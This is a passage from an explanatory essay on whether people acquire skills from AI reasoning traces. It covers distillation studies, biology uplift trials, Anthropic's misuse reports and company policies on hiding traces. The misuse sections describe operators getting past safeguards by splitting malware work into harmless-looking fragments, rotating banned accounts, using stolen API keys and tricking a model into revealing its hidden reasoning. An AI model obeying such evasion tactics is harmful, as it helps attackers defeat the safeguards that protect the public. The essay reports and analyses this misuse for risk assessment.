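| 0.2 | 400 | 1,200 | about 1,380 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 4,800 | about 5,520 |

An effect of 0.4 is plausible, since people who only viewed a revised cover letter in Lira and colleagues' research gained 0.37 over those who practised alone. But a trace may be harder to learn from than a finished letter, and three weeks is a long time to remember it. A trial that could detect 0.2 would therefore be safer, and it would be feasible, since several of the online experiments described here recruited more than 500 people.

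Researchers could recruit fewer people by testing everyone beforehand. If scores on that test correlated at 0.5 with the final ones, adjusting for them would cut the number needed by about a quarter, from 400 in each group to 300. But comparing all three groups makes a false positive more likely. A common correction uses a stricter threshold for each comparison, which raises the requirement to about 21 / d², or roughly 525 people in each group for an effect of 0.2.

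Comparing the summary group with the answer-only group would show what people learn from the kind of trace that many companies display. Comparing the raw-trace group with the summary group would show whether hiding the raw trace reduces learning. Replacing raw traces with summaries might instead make the technique easier to learn, if people learn more from a clear summary than from hundreds of untidy steps.

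Even 400 people in each group might not be enough if only a few of them learn. If one reader in ten improves by a full standard deviation and the rest don't improve, the average effect would be only about 0.1 standard deviations, which would take around 1,600 people in each group to detect. It would be more practical to recruit people with relevant experience and pay them based on their scores on the later test, so they have a reason to study the trace.

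## If traces teach other models, do they also teach people?

Nobody seems to have run that trial with people, but AI developers often do something similar with models. In distillation, they train one model, the student, on text from another, the teacher, and then test the student on new problems. Students usually do better when the text includes the teacher's reasoning trace. Even if a small model can learn a method this way, that doesn't show that a person can.

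### How a model learns from traces

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with questions whose answers they know. The teacher model writes a trace and an answer for each one, and the developers discard the cases where the answer is wrong. They then train the student model to reproduce the rest. They often have only the teacher's text, because companies tend not to release the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

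The student predicts that text one token at a time. Each prediction incurs a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. In the trace of Euclid's algorithm, for example, dividing 1,071 by 462 leaves 147. If "147" is a single token and the student gives it a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61. If the student gives it 0.9, the penalty is only 0.11. The training software adds up these penalties:

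L = −Σ ln p(token | question and earlier tokens)

It then slightly changes the student's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce L. Finally, the developers give the student new questions without the teacher, the equivalent of an unaided test.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, on only 1,000 traces from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Afterwards, the model solved 15 of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition for high-school students, up from 8. A grading model judged only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 solutions correct. The researchers had kept the wrong ones because they cared more about the reasoning process than the answers.

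This before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the traces and how much from the answers. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, separated the two. They had two large open-weight models each write about 283,000 correct traces, mostly on medicine and mathematics. Two other models shortened the traces, and the researchers trained student models on raw traces, shortened traces or answers alone. The table gives the percentage of test questions that three student models answered correctly. It covers traces from the wordier of the two large models and the training method that needed fewer computing resources.

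| Student | Raw traces | Shortened to about 14% | Shortened to about 9% | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.8 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 39.0 |

Every student model scored best overall when trained on raw traces, but traces a seventh as long gave 45 to 84 per cent of the same improvement over training on answers alone. The true improvement may be smaller, because some models trained only on answers kept writing until they reached the length limit, which probably lowered their scores.

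The content of the shortened traces mattered as well as their length. When Griot and colleagues cut each raw trace off at the length of the shortest version, the two weaker student models in the table learned less than they did from a rewritten trace of the same length. On mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was an exception to the success of raw traces, scoring 45.8 per cent after training on them and 58.1 per cent after training on the longer of the shortened versions. It had learned from the teacher model to write at length and often ran out of space before reaching an answer.

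### Distillation on an industrial scale

Distillation is a normal way to make cheaper models, but some companies also distill competitors' models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes covert campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese labs. Alibaba's was the largest and targeted Claude's reasoning in particular. It involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the same months, over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days, over 3.4 million to Zhipu in 17 days and over 400,000 to Xiaomi in 20 days.

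Anthropic made these attributions, and the labs are its competitors. We also can't tell from the totals how many traces the labs used for training. In one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Still, labs probably wouldn't go to this trouble if the text were useless to a student model, and that usefulness is one reason companies hide raw traces.

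Anthropic also says its own research found that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber security even when the training text contains little about either. It gives no figures, but a plausible explanation is that better general reasoning helps with almost any task. People transfer what they learn to other tasks less easily, as Sweller and Cooper found with algebra.

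### Traces that help models can be hard to read

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* tested the same kinds of trace on models and people. The task was to read a list of dated facts about someone and answer a question about which events overlapped. An invented example is "Which club did this footballer play for while studying for a degree?"

The researchers trained four small Llama and Qwen models, with 1 billion to 8 billion weights, on 3,798 of these questions and tested them on 950 others. They compared four kinds of trace: raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces in under 100 words, explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, and short, correct traces that a program built from the relevant facts. Training on raw traces gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B.

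They then recruited 100 people online, 25 for each kind of trace. Each participant saw five questions with the model's answer and trace, and rated the trace after each question. At the end, participants rated how demanding and frustrating the task had been. All ratings ran from 1 to 5.

| Kind of trace | Accuracy of student models | "I understood the reasoning" | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand | Frustration |
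|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw R1 trace | Usually highest | 3.46 | 3.46 | 4.65 | 4.58 |
| Summary | In between | 4.55 | 4.54 | 2.87 | 2.04 |
| Later explanation | In between | 4.27 | 4.28 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| Program-built trace | Among the lowest | 4.56 | 4.84 | 2.31 | 2.42 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but numbers like 3.46 are more likely to be averages. People found raw traces significantly harder to understand than any other kind. The gap in mental demand between raw traces and summaries was large but not statistically significant.

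People found the program-built traces the easiest to follow, yet these traces were among the least useful for training models. This suggests that a trace's usefulness to a model is not a good guide to its usefulness to a person.

But the study doesn't rule out that people can learn from raw traces. A rating of 3.46 is above the midpoint, so on average people slightly agreed that they had understood, and the ratings don't measure what they learned. The questions were also easy enough to answer from one or two facts, which left little technique to learn. Experts reading traces on a difficult subject might respond differently, and so might larger student models.

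Another experiment gave models traces to read without training on them, which is closer to what a person does. For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 traces from 12 open-weight reasoning models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They showed two much weaker models the first part of a trace, asked them to finish the problem, and repeated this with progressively longer parts. A trace scored well if the weak models could reach the right answer after seeing only a short part of it.

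The most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th on this measure. Across all 12, accuracy had a weak negative correlation with how much the traces helped (−0.39), while longer traces tended to help more (+0.68). Some of the most helpful traces were also very repetitive. The rankings stayed broadly similar when Roytburg and colleagues left out the parts of each trace where the correct answer had already appeared, so the weak models weren't just copying the answer.

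A highly capable model may skip steps that weaker models need, and human readers could have the same problem. Length and repetition didn't seem to hurt the weak models, but people in the R1 study gave their lowest ratings to the raw traces, which are often wordy. That study didn't test whether wordiness caused the low ratings. The weak models also had the trace while solving the same problem, so even for models the result measures help during a task rather than learning. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test human readers, which they list as a limitation.

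### Why the two kinds of learner differ

A model can train on far more traces than a person is likely to read. The raw traces from the wordier teacher model in *Compress-Distill* averaged about 7,100 characters, or roughly 1,200 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need about five minutes to read each trace and about 23,600 hours to read the whole set, which is about eight years of reading eight hours every day.

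The 1,000 traces in *s1* are a more realistic number for a person to read, but the model trained on them was not a beginner. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the trillions of tokens in its original training already included a great deal of reasoning, and that the traces only activated an ability it had. If so, the closest human equivalent is a trained mathematician who picks up a better way of working. A novice would have much less ability for the same traces to activate.

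Length and repetition also affect people and student models differently. A student model processes every token, so a repeated check is just more text to predict, but a person has to keep track of it and may get bored or skip ahead.

A student model can also benefit from copying the length of the traces. When Muennighoff and colleagues kept their trained model from finishing by adding the word "Wait" to its reasoning, it solved 17 of 30 competition problems instead of 15, raising its score from 50.0 to 56.7 per cent with no further training. Distillation may therefore pass on, in part, a habit of writing out more working. A person can learn to check an answer twice, but can't write thousands of words on every problem in a few seconds.

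Models and people differ most in what changes when they learn. Training software adjusts the student model's weights directly, and those changes remain when the traces are gone. Training therefore ensures that the learner attends to the trace and that the learning lasts, which are two of the five conditions for a trace to teach a skill. A person may not attend to the trace, or may forget what they learned from it.

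Unlike a model being trained on traces, a person can ask why a step works, try it on a different case and state a general rule after seeing one good example. A person might therefore learn more than a model from a single clear trace, though the model would learn far more from 100,000 untidy ones.

### From student models to people

Distillation is good evidence for the first condition, that traces contain a reusable method. Student models trained on traces did better on new questions than those trained only on answers, and they often learned more from rewritten traces than from raw traces cut to the same length. The evidence comes from harmless subjects, but there is no obvious reason traces on sensitive ones would differ, unless the model refuses or leaves out the useful steps.

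A model's improvement after training on traces is weaker evidence that a person could find the method in the text. The R1 study cites earlier experiments in which models sometimes did better after training on traces with incorrect reasoning and correct answers. A student model can evidently benefit from patterns in a trace that don't soundly explain the answer, but a person who read the same trace carefully might learn something false.

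The best evidence that the same material can teach both AI models and people comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for strategic ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play far better than any human. They kept only the ideas that another neural network could learn from examples, then showed four grandmasters puzzles based on them, along with AlphaZero's solutions. Each grandmaster worked through 36 to 48 puzzles. After studying the solutions, all four solved a larger share of new puzzles than they had before, improving by 6, 16, 25 and 42 percentage points.

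So a machine student can help select material that people may also be able to learn. But the study had no control group, and the grandmasters might have improved just by getting used to the puzzles. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the study preliminary in the published version. The learners were also current or former world champions studying carefully chosen moves, which is very different from a novice reading a raw trace.

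For sensitive skills, distillation may matter more for what the student model can do than for what it implies about human learning. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model distilled from it. If the distilled model's developer releases its weights openly, someone who could never learn the technique from a trace can download the model and have it do the task, and no company can refuse the request.

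## Do novices and criminals acquire sensitive skills from AI?

Someone who can get a model to do a task has less reason to learn how to do it. The evidence on whether people pick up sensitive skills anyway comes from trials in which novices attempt biology tasks with and without AI, and from Anthropic's published accounts of criminals, spies and others who misused Claude. Both mostly show what people achieved while they still had access to a model.

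### Eight weeks at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on work, which took place in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked in four-hour sessions without a teacher or a written procedure, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

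Seventy-six people, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous biology questions, so this wasn't a test of safeguards. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI beforehand.

The main measure was whether people finished three core tasks: growing living cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus.

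| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, among regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only nine people finished all three tasks, so the top row is weak evidence. It is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

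Cell culture is more informative because more people succeeded at it. The gap between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among regular attenders. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks. For 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

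Experts had expected a much clearer result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, surveyed 30 people with strong records in forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was that 27 per cent of people with AI and 12 per cent without it would finish the core tasks.

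People who used the models more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model.

Romero-Severson and colleagues had earlier run a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to get bacteria to produce the precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT had succeeded. The paper gives the other group's total as three, but the successes it describes add up to two. Staff helped anyone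 who got stuck. With groups this small, the pilot mainly showed that such a trial is possible.

### Better answers on a screen

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems that they could solve at a computer. The eight sets ranged from multiple-choice questions on virology to programming tasks, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each.

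In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices' accuracy was about 5 per cent with only the internet and just over 17 per cent with AI, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper reports the difference as 4.16 times, which appears to be a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it. Experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22.2 per cent.

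Yet the models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent and a model alone scored 49.2 per cent. On another biology test, the scores were 42.2 and 60.5 per cent. Novices with AI beat the best model on a general test of difficult questions, but that result is less reliable because a few participants had found some of the questions online.

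If a model scores 49 per cent alone and 25 per cent with a person in charge, the person has probably contributed little knowledge of biology. About 80 per cent of the participants with AI got direct answers to key questions from it. Their submissions were longer than those written without AI and had more of the step-by-step lists typical of reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these submissions often contained text the model had written. Access to AI did not significantly change how often people gave their own explanations. Like the software developers who let an assistant write their code, these participants could produce good work without understanding it.

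Novices did no better with AI on one long virology task, scoring 53.4 per cent with it and 58.2 per cent without. They had all received the research paper that described the relevant method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for the method, the step where AI would have helped most. The result is uncertain because participants' instructions accidentally omitted a required section and the models sometimes refused to answer. But it suggests that a good written source can replace much of what a novice gets from AI. If so, reasoning traces would add little for a skill that the published literature already explains well.

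### Tacit knowledge and bad advice

Tacit knowledge is one likely reason that AI helped more with tasks on a screen than with work at the lab bench. A novice told to check that cells look healthy won't know what to look for if they have never seen healthy cells. Similarly, keeping samples free of contamination depends on many small habits that experienced people rarely describe. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey this knowledge better than text, which would help explain why people valued YouTube so highly. The videos may not have worked, though, since watching a skill can raise people's confidence without improving their performance.

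Some of the missing knowledge is also specific to one room and the machines in it. While preparing their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but it repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had none. Switching to a text-based reasoning model seemed to solve this, but people then complained that its long replies slowed them down.

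The models also got facts wrong, so tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In the cloning task, they often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right ones about as often. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found frequent incorrect advice in the participants' conversations. Novices had little basis for doubting advice that an expert might have recognized as wrong.

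The internet group's results are also evidence that tacit knowledge is not an absolute barrier. Specialists had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a mentor, but more than half of this group managed it with no AI and no teacher. They had eight weeks and could try as often as they liked, and practice evidently taught many of them what written instructions could not.

On the screen tasks, people could also submit what the model wrote. In the laboratory, they still had to do all the handling themselves, even when the model gave them a correct answer. A high score on a screen task is therefore weaker evidence of a person's own ability than success in a laboratory.

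Better models would remove some of these obstacles. Rodriguez and colleagues found that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In their example, a 2025 model chose the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method for a task, and a 2026 model chose the right ones. Someone repeating the trial now might well find a larger benefit, at least in cloning. It is less clear that better advice would improve manual technique much. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports a similar divide among professional scientists, who use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

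No published trial appears to have repeated the eight-week experiment with 2026 models. A co-author of the experiment, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains why trials lag behind new models. The experiment cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. The co-author proposes a new round of trials every six months, and warns that even a good trial may underestimate a model if participants are slow to learn how to use it.

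### Nobody took the AI away

None of these trials was designed to test what people could do without AI after using it. Hong and colleagues collected their last data on the final day, when participants still had their original tools. In the Los Alamos pilot, people with ChatGPT kept it for their second attempt. None of the trials compared people who saw reasoning traces with people who didn't.

Some of Hong's participants almost certainly learned something. To succeed at cell culture, they had to complete the procedure three times in a row, which would be difficult for someone who was only following instructions and getting lucky. By the third time, many may no longer have needed the model. Withdrawing the model for the last week would have been an easy way to test this.

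The trial by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to an unaided test, though only by accident. The researchers had the ten people who answered the written questions alternate between tasks with and without AI, to cancel out differences in ability. The people who scored 5.1 per cent on the virology problems without AI could therefore use it for other tasks during the same two months. If working with AI had taught them a widely useful method, their unaided scores should have been higher.

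That is weak evidence against learning. The average combines early tasks, which people did before they could learn much, with later ones. The questions covered different subjects, so a person might have learned to answer one kind and never seen it again. These participants also earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, and nobody had asked them to study. Comparing their unaided scores from the first and last weeks would be more informative.

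### Criminals who seemed unable to work alone

Criminals and spies have stronger reasons to succeed than paid participants, and some of them use AI for months. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a seller in Britain who used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and charged $400 to $1,200 for a package. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written the harder parts or fixed problems without Claude. It described this kind of competence as "outsourced rather than acquired".

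The same report covers North Koreans who used false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies and earn money for their government. About 80 per cent of their use of Claude was consistent with having a job. They appeared unable to write code, fix faults or correspond professionally without help, yet they passed interviews and did work that satisfied their employers. North Korea used to train such workers for years at leading universities, but Anthropic describes the competence of these workers as "simulated rather than possessed".

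If that is right, people can receive step-by-step help with a skill day after day and still not learn it. The North Koreans were much like students who copy answers from a chatbot, because their employers wanted finished work, which Claude could supply whether or not the North Koreans understood it.

But people often ask for help with things they could do themselves, so heavy use in a company's logs can be a sign of convenience as well as inability. Another case in the report concerns a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but still left most of the programming to Claude. Anthropic's re-created examples of the North Koreans' messages also include requests to explain code, which is how some of the more successful learners in the software trial used their assistant. The report doesn't follow individual workers over time, so it can't show whether any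 of them improved.

### Agents that do the work

By the time of Anthropic's September 2026 report, many operators had moved from asking AI for help to having it do the work. In most of the cyber operations the report describes, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack. People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents stole and decided how to profit from it. Members of one extortion network often set a general goal and may not have understood the systems they were breaking into.

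A French-speaking political activist working alone targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14 of them. In an espionage operation that Anthropic links to Russia, people intervened mainly to adjust the instructions that drove their automated workflows. Outside computing too, an operator aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to write to potential recruits in Syria in the local dialect and to translate their replies. The operator knew no Arabic and, with Claude, did not need to learn it.

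No case in the report clearly shows someone gaining a sensitive skill that they could then use without AI. Three come fairly close:

- Two members of a Chinese hacking group were undergraduates studying computing. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. They may well have learned from the work, but they also had formal training, and their agents did much of the searching for software flaws.
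- Someone running an online influence campaign was preparing a course to teach the method to others.
- A local state security bureau in China wrote a manual on using AI for surveillance.

The course and the manual teach people how to get an AI system to do the work, so someone who has learned only that still needs a model.

A person can also become less dependent on an AI company without learning much. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a national surveillance platform that runs on the customer's own computers with a local model. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the platform kept working. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons returned to Claude within hours of an apparently failed test to find out what had gone wrong, but it had also built simulation software that worked without Claude. Both programs outlasted access to Claude, regardless of how much the people had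 learned.

### What a company cannot see

Anthropic sees what people do with Claude, but not what they do with other models or alone, which makes learning especially hard to detect. Someone who has learned a technique may send fewer requests or stop altogether, so the logs will overrepresent users who still depend on Claude. Anthropic also stops seeing a user's activity once it bans them, which is when their ability to work without Claude would be tested.

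Anthropic selected further when it decided which cases to publish. It says that they "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. That favors operations that ran almost by themselves over a person who learned to break into systems by asking sensible questions for six months. Such a person might also look just like a student. The cases show that people can do serious harm without acquiring the skill themselves, but not how often people do acquire it. Anthropic also doesn't say whether any of these operators read Claude's reasoning.

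### The substitution argument

Learning a skill may not make people much more dangerous if a capable model can already do the task for them. If one company bans them, they can often find another model. On this argument, a learned skill adds risk mainly when a person no longer has access to any capable model.

Several of Anthropic's cases support the second step. The operator of a platform that served virologists in unsupported countries regained access within days of a ban. The operator had already arranged for another company's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. A researcher in China who was developing military targeting software connected it to a model on an internal network. Someone producing fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. The French-speaking activist used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers to run a month-long campaign.

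However, these people found a way round the controls, and those who gave up are less likely to appear in a report about notable threats. In one case from the August 2025 report, Anthropic banned two of four accounts belonging to a North Korean hacking group before they sent any requests, and the group abandoned the other two. The group may have gone to another AI company, but not everyone who loses access will find an equally good replacement.

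Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose 1,000 people use AI for a sensitive task, and 10 per cent of them retain the skill. Suppose that 20 per cent of those people later lack a capable model. Then

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02,

so 2 per cent of the original group, or 20 people, can do something alone that they would otherwise have been unable to do. The other 80 people who learned the skill still have a model that could do the task for them.

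The answer depends heavily on both assumptions. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | Retain the skill | Of those, later lack a model | Gain independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Capable models are easy to download | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Strict controls apply to every capable model | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| People learn three times as well | 30% | 20% | 6% |

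Whether users retain a skill therefore matters more if controls on models work. As long as anyone can download a model that does the task, hiding a technique protects very little. But if governments and companies restricted every capable model, people who had already learned the technique would still know it.

Some of those 20 people would have learned the same technique from the answer, a follow-up question or a textbook, so the effect of showing traces is smaller than 2 per cent. If half of them would have, traces account for only ten people, or 1 per cent. Even so, the risk may not be small, because one person can do a great deal of harm.

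### Why skill can matter while the model is still there

The biology trials give some reason to doubt the substitution argument's assumption that a model is just as useful to someone who doesn't understand the task as to someone who does. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices often did worse than the models they were using, partly because they used them badly. Participants in Hong's trial asked for the wrong materials because they couldn't tell good advice from bad. Someone who had learned the technique might have asked a better question or noticed the mistake.

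Skill can also help people get around a model's refusals. In one of the September 2026 cases, someone in Iran split malware development into tasks that each looked like ordinary web programming. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the work arrived in fragments. Splitting up a job this way requires some idea of its parts and how they fit together. A trace that sets out the order of the steps could teach a reader this, even if the reader never learned to carry out each step without help.

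The third reply is that people who work without a model leave no record with an AI company. Anthropic found all these cases through its own monitoring or tips from others, and was then able to ban accounts, warn other companies and pass information to governments. These measures don't work against someone who no longer needs to ask a model for help. A skilled person might also use AI only for the harmless parts of a job and do the incriminating part alone. Even someone who could easily find another model may prefer to work without one to avoid leaving a record.

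Another invented example illustrates how much these replies could matter. If 100 people in 1,000 retain the skill, only the 20 who later lack a model count under the substitution argument. But if the skill also makes each of the other 80 more dangerous, by a quarter as much, together they add 80 × 0.25 = 20. This equals the first group's contribution, so the total doubles.

Whether a quarter is too high or too low depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so someone with half-learned biology might even do worse by overruling good advice. An operator's judgement may also become less valuable as agents get better at checking their own work. The people in the extortion network did serious damage, though they may not have understood the systems they attacked. None of the biology trials here tested experts with AI, so they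 don't show how much expertise adds to a good model.

AI is least able to substitute for manual skills. A model can write a program or a plan, but participants in Hong's trial had to do all the handling themselves. Anyone who became competent at cell culture over the trial's eight weeks gained an ability that the models didn't have. Much of that ability probably came from repeated practice, which a reasoning trace can't provide, but AI may have sped up the learning, since participants who had it succeeded about six days sooner.

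## What do AI companies show or hide, and why?

Companies have had to decide whether to show reasoning traces without knowing how much users learn from them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI now give most developers at most a summary of the raw trace. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights, still shows the trace itself. Not all of the American companies hid their traces from the start, and their stated reasons for hiding them concern rivals, jailbreaks and monitoring more than what users might learn.

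### How the policies changed

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning trace. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that the company wanted to check the trace for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. For this to work, the model has to write freely, so OpenAI couldn't train the trace to follow its content rules or to please readers. But a trace without that training might contain things OpenAI didn't want users to see. The company also mentioned user experience and competitive advantage, without explaining either.

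OpenAI hid o1's reasoning trace from ChatGPT users and showed them a summary written by a model instead. It admitted that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and tried to make up for some of them by training o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer. If that training worked, users couldn't see much of the working but could still find most of the technique in o1's answers.

Developers who used o1 through OpenAI's programming interface paid for every token of its reasoning but didn't receive even the summary that ChatGPT users saw, as Asimov's Addendum pointed out in *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*. OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to trick o1 into revealing its full trace, according to Jackson (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*.

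In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which showed its full reasoning trace and did about as well as o1 on several tests. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 solved 65.9 per cent of one set of coding problems, compared with 63.4 per cent for o1. An early guide from DeepSeek told developers that they could "view, display, and distill" the trace, whereas OpenAI hoped to prevent distillation.

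Within weeks OpenAI gave users of o3-mini a longer summary. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the earlier overviews were so brief that developers struggled to follow the model's logic and adjust their prompts. A representative told Jackson that the raw trace would stay hidden because "it's hard to understand". The new process simplified the trace, removed unsafe parts and translated it into the user's language. OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, gave a more commercial reason on Reddit, writing that showing everything "leads to competitive distillation", although he knew that keen users wanted it.

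Later that February, Anthropic went further than OpenAI and showed the raw trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its app and to developers. Anthropic expected this to help users check answers and get better ones, and to help researchers notice when a model's reasoning contradicted its answer to the user. It also thought people would find the traces interesting. Some of its researchers with backgrounds in mathematics and physics had found Claude's way of working "eerily similar" to theirs.

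Anthropic showed Claude's reasoning except for potentially harmful material on subjects such as child safety, cyber attacks and dangerous weapons, which it encrypted. Users saw a message that the rest was unavailable, but Claude could still use the hidden passage to reach its answer. Anthropic called the visible trace a research preview and said it would reconsider whether to show it for more capable models.

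Anthropic reconsidered after three months, and with Claude 4, in May 2025, it introduced summaries written by a smaller model. The change was modest at first. The company said only about 5 per cent of traces were long enough to need condensing, and customers who wanted every raw trace could ask its sales staff about a "Developer Mode". Anthropic said the update was meant to keep the reasoning visible "while better securing our models", according to Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025).

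xAI seems to have made a similar change, though the evidence comes from companies that resell its models. Box lists the raw traces of Grok 3 Mini, released in April 2025, as accessible. For Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI released that August, Oracle's *New Summarized Thinking Traces for xAI Grok Code Fast 1* offers summaries.

Anthropic has since become stricter. On models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, developers have to request even the summary. Anthropic recommends leaving it out when an app won't display it, so that the answer starts to appear sooner. Several of the newest models may also refuse when a user asks them to include their internal reasoning in the answer.

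### What developers receive now

The companies' current guides are fairly specific about what a developer can see. The main ones, besides Anthropic's and OpenAI's, are Google's *Gemini thinking*, xAI's *Reasoning* and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. These rules change often, so the dates in the table matter.

| Company | Guide as of | Reasoning | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25 November 2026 | Summary, which newer models return only on request | Tool calls readable; short progress notes on request |
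| OpenAI | 22 November 2026 | Summary on request | Calls to the developer's own tools readable |
| xAI | 23 November 2026 | Summary for Grok 4.7; the full reasoning is encrypted | Results from tools on xAI's servers encrypted |
| Google | 24 June 2026 | Summary on request | Tool calls listed in order with the reasoning steps |
| DeepSeek | 25 August 2026 | The trace itself, by default | Tool calls readable, with the reasoning before each one |

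Google's guide covers models only up to Gemini 3.5, so newer ones may work differently. Requesting a summary doesn't always produce one. Google warns that a simple question may involve too little reasoning to summarise, and that some reasoning with images has no summary in words. OpenAI may require an organisation to verify its identity before giving it summaries from the latest models.

What a company shows also depends on how it distributes the model. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning traces of its commercial models but gives full access to those of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, as a developer notes in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*.

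The table may not match what someone sees in the ChatGPT or Claude app, because a company can follow different rules in its app. With o1, for example, ChatGPT users got a summary of its reasoning, but developers got nothing.

Tool use is much harder to hide than reasoning, because the developer's program usually has to receive each call in readable form. In an example from DeepSeek's guide, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model reasons that it needs the date first, calls a calendar tool, and then calls a weather tool with the next day's date. Someone who saw only the two calls and their results could work out the same procedure.

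The same is true of an agent that looks for faults in software. Hiding the reasoning removes the explanation for each step, which a competent programmer could often work out but a novice may badly need. The companies have therefore put their strictest controls on the text that rivals most want, while developers can usually still read the record of which steps worked. xAI is a partial exception because it encrypts tool results, but only for tools that run on its own servers.

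Some agents also describe what they are doing, as in the status line about the failing login test. Anthropic lets developers show these notes while keeping the reasoning hidden, but its models write fewer of them in long chains of tool calls, where a learner would probably need them most. OpenAI's guide describes similar messages, such as one saying that the model will inspect the logs before summarising the cause of a fault.

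### The reasons companies give

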